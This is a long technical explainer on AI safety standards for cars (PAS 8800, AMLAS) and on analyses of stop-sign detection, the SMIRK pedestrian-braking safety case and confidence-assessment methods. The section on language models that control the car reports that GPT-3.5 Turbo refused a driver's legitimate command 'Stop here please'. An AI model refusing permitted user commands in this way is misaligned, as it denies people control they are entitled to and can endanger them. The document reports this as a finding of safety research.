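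PAS 8800 takes much of its general framework from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry technical report on AI and functional safety, including material on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, and redundant designs. TR 5469 sorts AI by how a product uses it and by how well existing standards can show that the technology is safe. PAS 8800 does not explicitly adopt those categories, but it does place an AI technology in TR 5469's Class I if ISO 26262 alone is enough for it.

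### From missed signs to a requirement for each frame

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is BSI's worked example. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, is the lead author of AMLAS, a method for arguing that an ML component is safe. The component in the example finds traffic signs in video from a self-driving car's camera. Software first cleans up each image and may reject one that is too dark or too noisy. The detector then draws a box around each sign and identifies its type. Other software combines the result with information from other sources, tracks the objects, and decides what the car should do.

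The first step is to set a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the car should meet in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The detector sees each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the engineers also need to know how many frames the decision software requires before it acts. From the car's top speed and its braking on a poor road surface they work out how far away it must recognise the sign. Hawkins publishes no figures for these steps, only the three safety requirements that result:

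- The detector must correctly find stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one, "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The false-detection requirement matters because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The requirement most plausibly allows false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, but it could also be read as forbidding only those the model makes with more than 99% confidence.

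Hawkins next turns the safety requirements into requirements that a machine-learning team can test. The detector's mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines several kinds of error, must be at least 0.90 across a table of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

### The data and the model

Five data requirements follow. The example describes how a team would check a set of about 52,000 images of German roads, containing 43 classes of sign, against them:

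| Data requirement | How the team meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Staff remove images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even a partly hidden one | Labellers receive training, and the team checks random samples |
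| Every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of images | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| Images cover every viable combination of conditions | The team adds artificial images, because heavy rain is too rare in the real ones |

The second and fourth checks are weaker than they look. Removing German signs does not add the British signs missing from the German pictures, and merging wildlife warnings makes the classes equal by redefining them. Because German traffic keeps to the right, even a familiar sign will often stand on the other side of the road in the UK. Matching cameras does not remove this possible distribution shift.

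The team starts from a network that a self-driving truck had used and trains many candidate models, holding back a fifth of the images in each class for internal tests. It keeps the candidates that meet both machine-learning requirements and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development build a separate set of images for the final verification. This matters because the best score among many candidates is partly luck, and testing the chosen model on new images removes that advantage.

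Hawkins states that the example does not address all the requirements of PAS 8800 and shows only one pass through a life cycle that a real project would repeat many times. The example's figures illustrate the method rather than a real product. Even so, a team that copied the method would copy its weak points, which a few calculations can identify.

### How many images each condition gets

The table of conditions has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If 52,000 images were spread evenly across them, each combination would have about 30, shared among all 43 classes of sign. Even if all 30 showed stop signs and the detector found every one, this would rule out only miss rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The safety requirement allows a miss rate of at most 5%, and showing that the detector meets it at the same confidence takes 59 stop-sign images without a miss.

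In practice, coverage would be worse, because with equal classes each type of sign has about 1,200 images, fewer than one for each combination of conditions. The fifth held back for internal tests contains about 240 stop signs, which is enough to check the overall miss rate if the images are independent. A detector that missed exactly 5% of these would meet the requirement on paper, but with no margin for chance. To show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%, the detector can miss at most 6 of the 240, or 2.5%.

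Hawkins asks only for viable combinations, and some of the 1,728 may never occur on a road. Even if only one in ten were viable, 59 error-free tests of each would take about 10,000 pictures of stop signs. Artificial images can make up the shortfall, and Hawkins has staff check samples of the images produced by generative AI. But thirty versions of one photograph with different amounts of rain added are far from 30 independent tests.

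A team could reduce the number by arguing that some conditions do not interact, so it does not need to test, for example, every kind of damage at every glare angle. PAS 8800 allows such an argument. The argument would rely on engineering judgement, and any error in it would add to assurance uncertainty without being reflected in the measured miss rate.

### Why frames do not add up to signs

The safety requirement is stated per frame, but the hazard is a missed sign. The chance of missing a sign depends partly on whether errors in successive frames are independent. Suppose the decision software uses three frames, each with a 5% chance of a miss. If the misses are independent, all three frames fail with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If whatever causes a miss in one frame also causes a miss in the others, the probability is 1 in 20.

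On a route with 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the detector would miss one sign every 16,000 miles at the first figure and 25 signs every 1,000 miles at the second. It meets the requirement in both cases.

Real frames will fall between these extremes, and a small group of difficult signs can account for most of the signs missed in all three frames. Suppose branches hide 2% of stop signs so badly that the detector misses them in every frame, and it misses the others in 3% of frames. Its overall miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%, which passes. But it misses about one sign in 50 in all three frames, 160 times as often as it would if misses were independent.

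The 95% figure also does not show when the misses happen. A car travelling at 30 mph takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 180 frames in that time. The detector could miss 5% of frames by missing the first nine of every approach, which would shorten the warning distance by four metres, or by missing every frame of one approach in 20, which could send the car through a junction without stopping.

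The choice of decision rule has a further effect, because a rule that catches more signs also lets through more false ones. With three independent frames, a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-detection rate, the results are:

| The car acts on a stop sign if the detector reports it in | Chance of missing a real sign | Chance of acting on a false one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one frame | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 34 |
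| At least two frames | 1 in 138 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| All three frames | 1 in 7 | 1 in a million |

The figure of 1 in 8,000 therefore applies to a car that brakes on a single detection. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-detection rate produces about 18 false stop signs a minute, so such a car would be intolerable to ride in unless it used other information, such as a map, to filter them out. If the frames are fully correlated, the car misses 1 sign in 20 and acts on a false one 1 time in 100, whichever braking rule it uses.

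A requirement stated for each approach to a sign would avoid the problem. Developers would count the approaches on which the car detected the sign too late to stop comfortably. Testing this requirement would take far more data. To support a miss rate of 1 in 8,000 at 95% confidence, the car would need about 24,000 independent approaches without a miss, whereas the single-frame requirement needs only 59 frames without a miss. The assumption that misses in different frames are independent makes up most of that difference, so an assurance argument has to defend it with evidence.

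### What the composite score leaves out

Mean average precision combines recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. The detector gives each detection a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lets in more false detections. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. "Mean" usually refers to an average over object classes, although the requirement in Hawkins's example concerns only stop signs.

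An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds 95% of stop signs. A detector could find 90% of them with no false detections and miss the rest at every threshold. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and count as zero beyond that, so its average precision would be exactly 0.90. It would pass, even though it would miss twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall a detector reaches, so only a score of at least 0.95 would guarantee that the detector can find 95% of signs.

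Even a higher score would not bound the miss rate on the road, because the score summarises performance across all thresholds and the car runs at only one. A detector with an excellent curve would still miss many signs if engineers set its threshold high to avoid needless braking. To show whether the detector meets the requirement, engineers need the miss rate at the chosen threshold, with its own confidence bound.

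Precision also depends on how many test frames contain a stop sign. If a detector finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of the other frames, about 99% of its detections are correct when half the test frames contain a stop sign. When only one frame in 1,000 does, as might happen on an ordinary drive, fewer than 9% are correct. Precision measured on a collection of sign photographs therefore can't show how often the car would brake for a sign that isn't there.

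Mean average precision judges position by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the car estimated distance only from the size of the box, an error of 1.2 metres would correspond to an overlap of about 0.97 at 80 metres and about 0.8 at 10 metres, so no single overlap limit can represent the 1.2-metre position requirement at every distance.

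Hawkins warns that anyone using a composite measure must understand how its parts combine, and asks the team to justify the 0.90 threshold against all three safety requirements. For position, he asks the team to show that any box that breaks the overlap limit also breaks the distance limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that any box more than 1.2 metres out of position also breaks the overlap limit. Otherwise, a detection that puts the sign in the wrong place can count as correct.

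Average precision is still a convenient way to compare candidate models before anyone has chosen a threshold. In the example, the team returns to the separate error rates when it chooses the final model, because it must weigh the consequences of a missed sign against those of a false detection. By then, a detector with too many misses has already met the formal requirement.

### The haze test

Fog is especially difficult for the camera in Hawkins's example, so the team must show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The team uses DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, to add artificial haze to the images and increase it step by step. The chosen model's mean average precision stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

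This is more informative than a single pass or fail because it shows where performance becomes unacceptable. But the example does not convert 0.5 into metres of visibility or into the low, medium and high fog levels in its table, so a reader can't tell whether the detector satisfies the requirement in high fog. It also reports no measurements of human drivers to compare with the detector.

The haze curve also varies only one condition at a time. The verification set includes harder mixtures, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, which experts chose because they cause problems for human drivers or earlier self-driving systems. Choosing mixtures this way is sensible when nobody can test all 1,728 combinations, but it covers only those the experts thought of.

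Hawkins notes that if the detector fails in dense fog, the vehicle's engineers could restrict the car to driving when fog is below a certain level. The car would then have to recognise when the fog exceeds that level, which is another perception task with its own errors. The example does not require the detector to indicate how reliable a particular output is, and its only form of abstention is rejecting poor images before they reach the model.

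### Confidence thresholds for hands-off driving

Later applications of PAS 8800 cover behaviour while the car is running in more detail. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars, derive requirements for software that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. In the hazard they consider, the car is on an ordinary fast road beside a motorway, and the software mistakes that road for the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

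Under ISO 26262 they rate this hazard below ASIL A, partly because the driver remains responsible for using the feature in the right place. Under ISO 21448 the same hazard needs a further assessment of residual risk, because it could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it. A low integrity level therefore doesn't prove that an ML component can't cause harm, particularly when the rating depends on a driver noticing the software's mistake.

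This analysis leads to nine requirements with illustrative numbers. The software must compute its confidence that the car is on a permitted road at least five times a second. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. Accuracy must not differ by more than two percentage points between types of area or between wet and dry roads. The accuracy requirement is valuable because it prevents good results on common roads from hiding poor ones on rare roads.

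One requirement sets two limits that seem inconsistent. At least 99% of classifications must be correct, and no more than one may be false in ten hours. At five outputs a second, a detector produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The limits are consistent only if "one false classification" means a whole episode of errors, and a developer would have to define an episode before testing.

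A more basic weakness of the confidence threshold is that none of the nine requirements specifies a calibrated score. A model that output 0.95 on the wrong road would never trigger the alert. Abbaspour and colleagues propose comparing measured risk with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and raising the threshold to 0.85 if the risk is too high. This could compensate for uniformly overconfident scores, but it would do little about errors the model makes with full confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the car meets the target would also take about three million independent kilometres without an event.

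### A safety cage for battery charge

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, applied PAS 8800 to a neural network that uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate how much charge remains in an electric car's battery (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

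They apply PAS 8800 to the AI system and its trained model, and ISO 26262 to the complete vehicle function and the parts that do not use AI. Between the AI system and the rest of the vehicle they place a safety cage, a simple monitor without AI that watches voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery reaches a dangerous state. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level by established methods. Unless the monitor catches every dangerous error, the network keeps some safety requirements, which developers have to meet under PAS 8800.

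The researchers tested how faulty inputs affect the network's estimates. A computer stores each reading as 64 binary digits, and they forced one digit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They then compared the resulting estimates with those from the correct readings. Voltage faults caused the largest errors. Temperature faults caused the smallest, even though forcing a digit to 0 distorted the temperature data most, so the size of an input error was a poor guide to the size of the error in the estimate.

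Some faults also stayed hidden for much of the discharge. For example, one digit of the voltage reading is already 1 while the battery is well charged, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing. Below about 44% charge, the digit should become 0 but stays at 1, and the estimate goes badly wrong. A short test on a full battery would have missed this fault.

Skoglund and colleagues used one existing network, trained on six discharge cycles at room temperature, and left testing the monitor for later. Their results show why the cage is needed, but not that it works. The results also concern broken inputs, which ISO 26262 already treats as sensor failures. The network's error on correct readings from an old or very cold battery is a separate question, closer to model uncertainty.

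### Language models that control the car

The stop-sign team could choose its images, count them and retrain its model. A carmaker that buys a large language model can do little of this, because another company trained the model on data the carmaker never sees. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines this problem using Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes a driver's spoken command, uses a language model to choose a matching script, and runs the script to control the car.

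Four models were each tested on 30 commands, though not in a moving car. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, with an average delay of 1.8 seconds from speech to action. A car at 30 mph travels about 25 metres in that time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before answering, took 105 seconds in the worst case. A correct answer doesn't improve safety if it arrives after the car has passed the junction, so a requirement for such a component has to limit the longest delay as well as the error rate.

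When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. The developers had built the car's software to obey that command, but a general-purpose model also learns when to refuse, and this one was not trained specifically for this car. The transcription software rendered another command, about leaving easily after an event, in Welsh. The car's software chose a script anyway, which happened to be the expected one. A component that could abstain would have asked the driver to repeat the command.

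The models chose the same script as a simple set of keyword rules in 57% to 70% of cases. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, because the rules sometimes produced odd choices, such as a change to the left lane in response to "Please speed up". Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. Faster models may fix the delays, but a carmaker would still have to find the longest delay of the model it installed.

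PAS 8800 treats a refusal like this as a matter of value alignment, meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and intentions. The researchers find only a few short sections on the subject. They map its suggestions, such as adversarial testing and specifying values, to methods that AI developers use, and conclude that several of these methods are untested in safety-critical products or available only to the company that trains the model. The clauses on data are even harder to apply, because a carmaker can't trace a safety requirement to a training set it has no access to.

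### Revision of PAS 8800 and TR 5469

ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned a plan to reissue it as a two-part specification. In October 2026 it registered projects for a full International Standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* is to set general requirements for any AI technology or application. Later parts are to set detailed requirements for machine learning. Until ISO finishes the new standard, the 2024 edition remains the published one.

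ISO/IEC TR 5469 also remains current, according to BSI's catalogue. Its intended successor, TS 22440, covers the same three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in a system guarded by a safety function that does not use AI, and as a tool for developing safety functions. According to ISO/IEC, developers are meant to use the first part of TS 22440 with existing functional-safety standards. BSI says that part also considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

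The committee behind PAS 8800 started two smaller projects in June 2026. One will be an ISO report on how to apply the document to automotive use cases. The other, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, addresses the choice of measure, which is a major problem in the stop-sign example. Both are planned as Technical Reports, so they can advise developers against relying on mean average precision but can't forbid it.

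## AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system: arguing that a pedestrian detector is safe

Under PAS 8800, carmakers have to argue that an AI component is acceptably safe, but few complete arguments are public. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building such an argument. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its Swedish developers published the software, the data and a complete AMLAS safety case, so anyone can check the argument against the test results.

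### The six stages

The York researchers released AMLAS as guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. Developers follow the six stages of AMLAS alongside their ordinary work, and go back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

| Stage | Work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the product's safety requirements the ML component has to meet | Descriptions of the product, the component and its environment |
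| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Expert reviews or simulations that check the translation |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Justified data requirements, results of the checks, three separate data sets |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | A log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data its developers have not used | Test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs |
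| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the product and monitor it | Integration tests, a log of assumptions about hardware and conditions of use |

In stage 3 the team checks that its data are relevant to the conditions of use, cover those conditions, balance the classes and have accurate labels. The verification data, however, should contain more of the difficult cases than the product would normally meet. Mathematical proofs can show that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, but these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

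AMLAS provides a template for the argument at each stage, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format for assurance cases. The team starts with the main claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims until it can support each one directly with evidence, recording how it divides them as a "strategy". Assumptions and context appear beside the claims that depend on them.

The top claim in the safety argument for a pedestrian detector is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. The team splits this into claims about development and deployment. To support the development claim, the team must show that the measurable requirements correctly express the safety requirements and that the model meets the measurable ones. A detector that passes every test could still be unsafe, because test results cannot show that the measurable requirements are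 right.

The top claim also depends on the engineers responsible for the whole product having identified the right safety requirements. An AMLAS case for the classifier in the Tempe car could have been sound even though the path-prediction software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history. Paterson and colleagues therefore advise combining AMLAS with guidance for the whole system, such as ISO 21448.

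### AMLAS in hospitals

Researchers have also applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scoping and requirements stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's advice could lead to them. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say it needs further work to fit reinforcement learning.

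A team working on software that helps diagnose prostate cancer discovered a new hazard only after deployment. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team therefore re-evaluated the hazard analysis behind stage 1, although the trained model had not changed.

### What SMIRK does

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a system that brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar finds an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks for impossibilities, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

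The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 items of documentation and evidence.

All the images come from the simulator. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scripted scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it at various speeds, angles and distances. Five geometric shapes represent everything that is not a pedestrian.

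| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The verification set contains 208,884 images, but they show only three people in 1,848 scenarios. The effective sample size for testing whether the detector works on people of varied appearance is therefore closer to three than to 200,000.

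### Requirements and results

The developers identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as easier to control because the driver can still brake, but cannot counteract sudden full braking. SMIRK therefore leaves control with the driver when its monitor rejects an object. This is reasonable compared with a car that has no such system. But emergency braking is meant for when the driver has not reacted, so the driver is a weak safeguard against a miss.

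Borg and colleagues took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, adapted the limits on misses and false detections from earlier research, and checked the 93% in simulation. They did not derive the figures from an acceptable number of accidents, as Hawkins's stop-sign method would require. Engineers who had not developed the model led the verification, with these results:

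| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The accuracy figures cover all images, including those with no pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector found the pedestrian 99.9% of the time alone and 98% of the time with the monitor. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, within the limit of 50.

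Without the monitor, SMIRK makes too many false detections. The developers set the detector's confidence threshold to produce a false detection rate of 0.1% on part of the development data, where the only shape was a cylinder. On the internal test data, with spheres and cones, the rate was 0.42%, so a threshold tuned on one unfamiliar object did not keep the rate as low for others.

With the monitor, SMIRK fails the requirement on runs of five images. In 99% of runs, the system must not miss a pedestrian more than once, so at most 1% of runs may fail. The observed failure rate was 2.3%, but the developers compared it with a limit of 3% and reported a pass. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the developers published both the requirement and the results.

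### The monitor and the construction worker

The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The developers trained it on the development images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the object. The developers first gave it the whole camera image, but the background obscured the differences between objects, so it now receives only the area around the detection. They switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

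On the verification data, the monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It rejected every geometric shape that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. In most of the remaining false detections, the detector had found a real child in the distance but its predicted box fitted poorly, so braking would have been correct.

The monitor also caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, where the car has least time to stop. It rejected about nine pedestrian images for every false detection it removed. This ratio would probably be better on a real road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian, so the monitor had few chances to remove false detections.

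The monitor wrongly rejected only 21 images in the internal tests, so they gave almost no warning of this. The difference comes mainly from the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. In the published breakdown by type of person, he accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 wrongly rejected images, or 92%. All three pedestrians followed the same scripts, so each should appear in about a third of the images within 50 metres. On that basis, SMIRK missed the construction worker in nearly 9% of his images, above the 7% limit, and the businesswoman in about 0.3% of hers.

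Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, including identifying pedestrians whatever their appearance. They treat children as the most difficult group, but within 50 metres SMIRK missed the pedestrian in less than 1% of images of children.

The likely reason is that the monitor was trained on images of people in casual and business clothes, and a construction worker looks different. It worked as designed by rejecting something unfamiliar, but road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a country road. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it in all later images, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether.

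### Tests of the whole system

The developers also ran the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape, chosen so that every pair of test conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked for all 25 pedestrians and none of the shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the pedestrian scenarios, and in another it slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. In the remaining one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hardly slowed. When the developers repeated the scenarios with small random changes, SMIRK again braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape.

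Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, 25 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 11% at 95% confidence. For ghost braking, 13 successes would rule out only rates above about 21%.

Borg and colleagues report other limits. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery barely varies, so the detector has seen very little other than pedestrians. All the human figures share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, which may have affected the system tests. The detector finds only 84% of pedestrians who are partly outside the camera's view, and 78% with the monitor. The researchers claim that the evidence is sufficient for the simulated road, but they have not worked out how the argument would change for a real car, and they warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one.

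### Four levels of doubt

SMIRK's test figures are precise, but their value depends on the assumptions behind them. Burton and Herd offer a way to examine those assumptions in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. They trace doubt about a safety argument to three sources: a complex and unpredictable environment, incomplete observations of it through sensors and data sets, and a technical system containing models whose behaviour people only partly understand.

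They then use a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to sort doubts by how far anyone can measure them:

| Level | What is uncertain | How to express it | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world itself | A variance | Whether the detector finds a distant child in one particular image |
| 2 | The probability that a statement is true | A probability with a confidence interval | The miss rate within 50 metres |
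| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Judgement, sometimes as a subjective probability | Whether three figures can represent all pedestrians |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes | A ranking or a description | What might appear on a real road |

A large test can remove nearly all the doubt at level 2 without reducing the doubt at level 3. If SMIRK's images were independent, its miss rate within 50 metres would be 3.2%, plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. That interval does not measure how well the system detects a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a woman in a long coat. Burton and Herd would call an argument strong only if the doubts are mild at all four levels.

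The developer looks for doubts at assurance claim points, which PAS 8800 also describes. Each point concerns an assertion about context (such as a definition of the environment), a piece of evidence or an inference. The developer has to give reasons for believing the assertion, list the doubts that remain and explain why they are too small to matter.

### One SMIRK claim under examination

SMIRK's safety case includes the claim that the component rejects input unlike its training data and so avoids ghost braking. The monitor is the evidence for this claim. Burton and Herd analyse the same kind of monitor for a pedestrian detector, so their questions apply directly to SMIRK.

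The context is the definition of unfamiliar input. In SMIRK's simulator the developers control everything that can appear, so they can define it with five shapes. On a real road the list would include deer, road signs, plastic bags and things nobody has thought of. The doubt would then be at level 4, and more simulated images of cubes would not reduce it.

The monitor rejected every shape that had fooled the detector, which is strong evidence within the simulator. Its relevance outside the simulator is a level 3 question, because the shapes are plain solids and the monitor has never processed a photograph. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests with artificial or altered images, although unfamiliar inputs are rare in use and therefore hard to sample realistically.

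The weakest of these points is the inference that the car should not brake for an object because the object is unfamiliar. The construction worker in SMIRK's own test data is a counterexample. The safety case uses the monitor to support its claim about ghost braking, but most of the harm the monitor does falls under a separate claim about missed pedestrians. Someone who checked only the ghost-braking claim would therefore find no fault with the monitor.

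Burton and Herd propose simplifying the requirement so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. SMIRK would then no longer have to recognize a worker in unusual clothes as a person, but it would brake for harmless objects unless something else filtered them out. They also suggest restricting the environment at first and relaxing the restrictions as experience on the road accumulates.

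They think a convincing safety argument may be possible when either the task or the system is well understood. SMIRK fits this description because its simulated road is very simple, even though its neural network is opaque. They conclude that current methods cannot produce a convincing argument when the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain. A pedestrian detector for city streets would be much closer to that case.

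### Putting a number on confidence

Assurance claim points produce a list of doubts but no overall score. Other researchers have tried to calculate how strongly a reader should believe the top claim. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares three such methods.

Hobbs and Lloyd's method treats the argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims beneath it. An assessor gives each piece of evidence a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If a claim needs all its supporting claims, and these are independent, a common rule for combining them is:

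belief in the claim = (1 − k) × Π [1 − wᵢ × (1 − bᵢ)]

Here bᵢ is the belief in supporting claim i, wᵢ is how much the main claim depends on it, and k is the doubt that would remain even if every supporting claim were true. The product runs over all the supporting claims.

Suppose an assessor of SMIRK's monitor is 95% sure that it rejects shapes reliably and 60% sure that the shapes represent real objects, and sets k at 0.02. If the claim depends completely on both, the result is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 56%. If the assessor decides, on the same evidence, that the claim depends only half as much on the shapes being representative (w = 0.5), the result is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 74%.

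The method by Idmessaoud and colleagues uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which an assessor can leave some belief unassigned. In ordinary probability, 50% can mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. The assessor rates each piece of evidence on two five-point scales, one for how acceptable the claim is and one for how confident that judgement is. Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, uses nine verbal levels from "reject" to "certain", and the assessor writes the rules for combining them.

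Burton and Herd object that such methods need reliable confidence values as inputs, but that these values are uncertain and subjective. This is a serious problem in the SMIRK example, where one debatable weight moved the answer by 18 percentage points.

Defenders of these methods can point out that an assessor who approves an argument without numbers makes the same judgements but leaves no record of them. Written values let two assessors find the step on which they disagree. Dempster-Shafer methods also distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence, and verbal levels avoid false precision. These are good reasons to use the methods to find weak steps, but the final figure is still not a measured probability, so a regulator could not sensibly compare 74% with a permitted accident rate.

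### How much work the methods take

Practitioners have named the extra effort as a key barrier to using these methods, and a 2017 review by Graydon and Holloway found no empirical evidence that they scale. Diemert and Weber estimate the effort with a mathematical model of an argument as a regular tree. They set its size from six published cases, including ones for a ventilator and for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. For an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, they obtain:

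| Method | Decisions, typical case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

In the typical case, software fills in default values for four-fifths of the reasoning steps. In the worst case, the assessor makes every decision. Certus would then take about 270 hours because someone would have to write a rule for every combination of verbal levels.

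Two or three days' work is small compared with the two-year project that produced SMIRK, although a team that retrained its model might have to repeat part of the assessment. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because Diemert and Weber chose the time for each decision by intuition. They allow five minutes for a decision about evidence and 30 seconds for a decision about how claims combine. The Dempster-Shafer method is slowest mainly because it needs two ratings for each piece of evidence, which they count as two five-minute decisions. If an assessor could give both ratings in five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 15.

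## Uncertainty wrappers: estimating the reliability of each output

SMIRK's monitor accepts or rejects each detection without estimating how likely it is to be wrong. With such an estimate for every output, a car could brake for a reliable detection and slow down for a doubtful one. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, use a method they call an uncertainty wrapper. It estimates the probability of error from outside the network instead of relying on the network's own confidence score.

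### Why the network's own score is not enough

A classifier calculates a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Training pushes the network's confidence in the correct class towards 1 on the training images, but does not compare that confidence with how often the network is right on new images. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) write in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that such confidence scores are mostly not real probabilities and tend to be overconfident.

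The score also does not necessarily fall when conditions change. The scores for all possible signs must add up to 1, so a network trained only on German traffic signs divides all its confidence among German signs, even if the photograph shows a Japanese one. According to *Defensive Perception* (2023), such changes are hard to detect on the road because they do not reliably lower the network's confidence.

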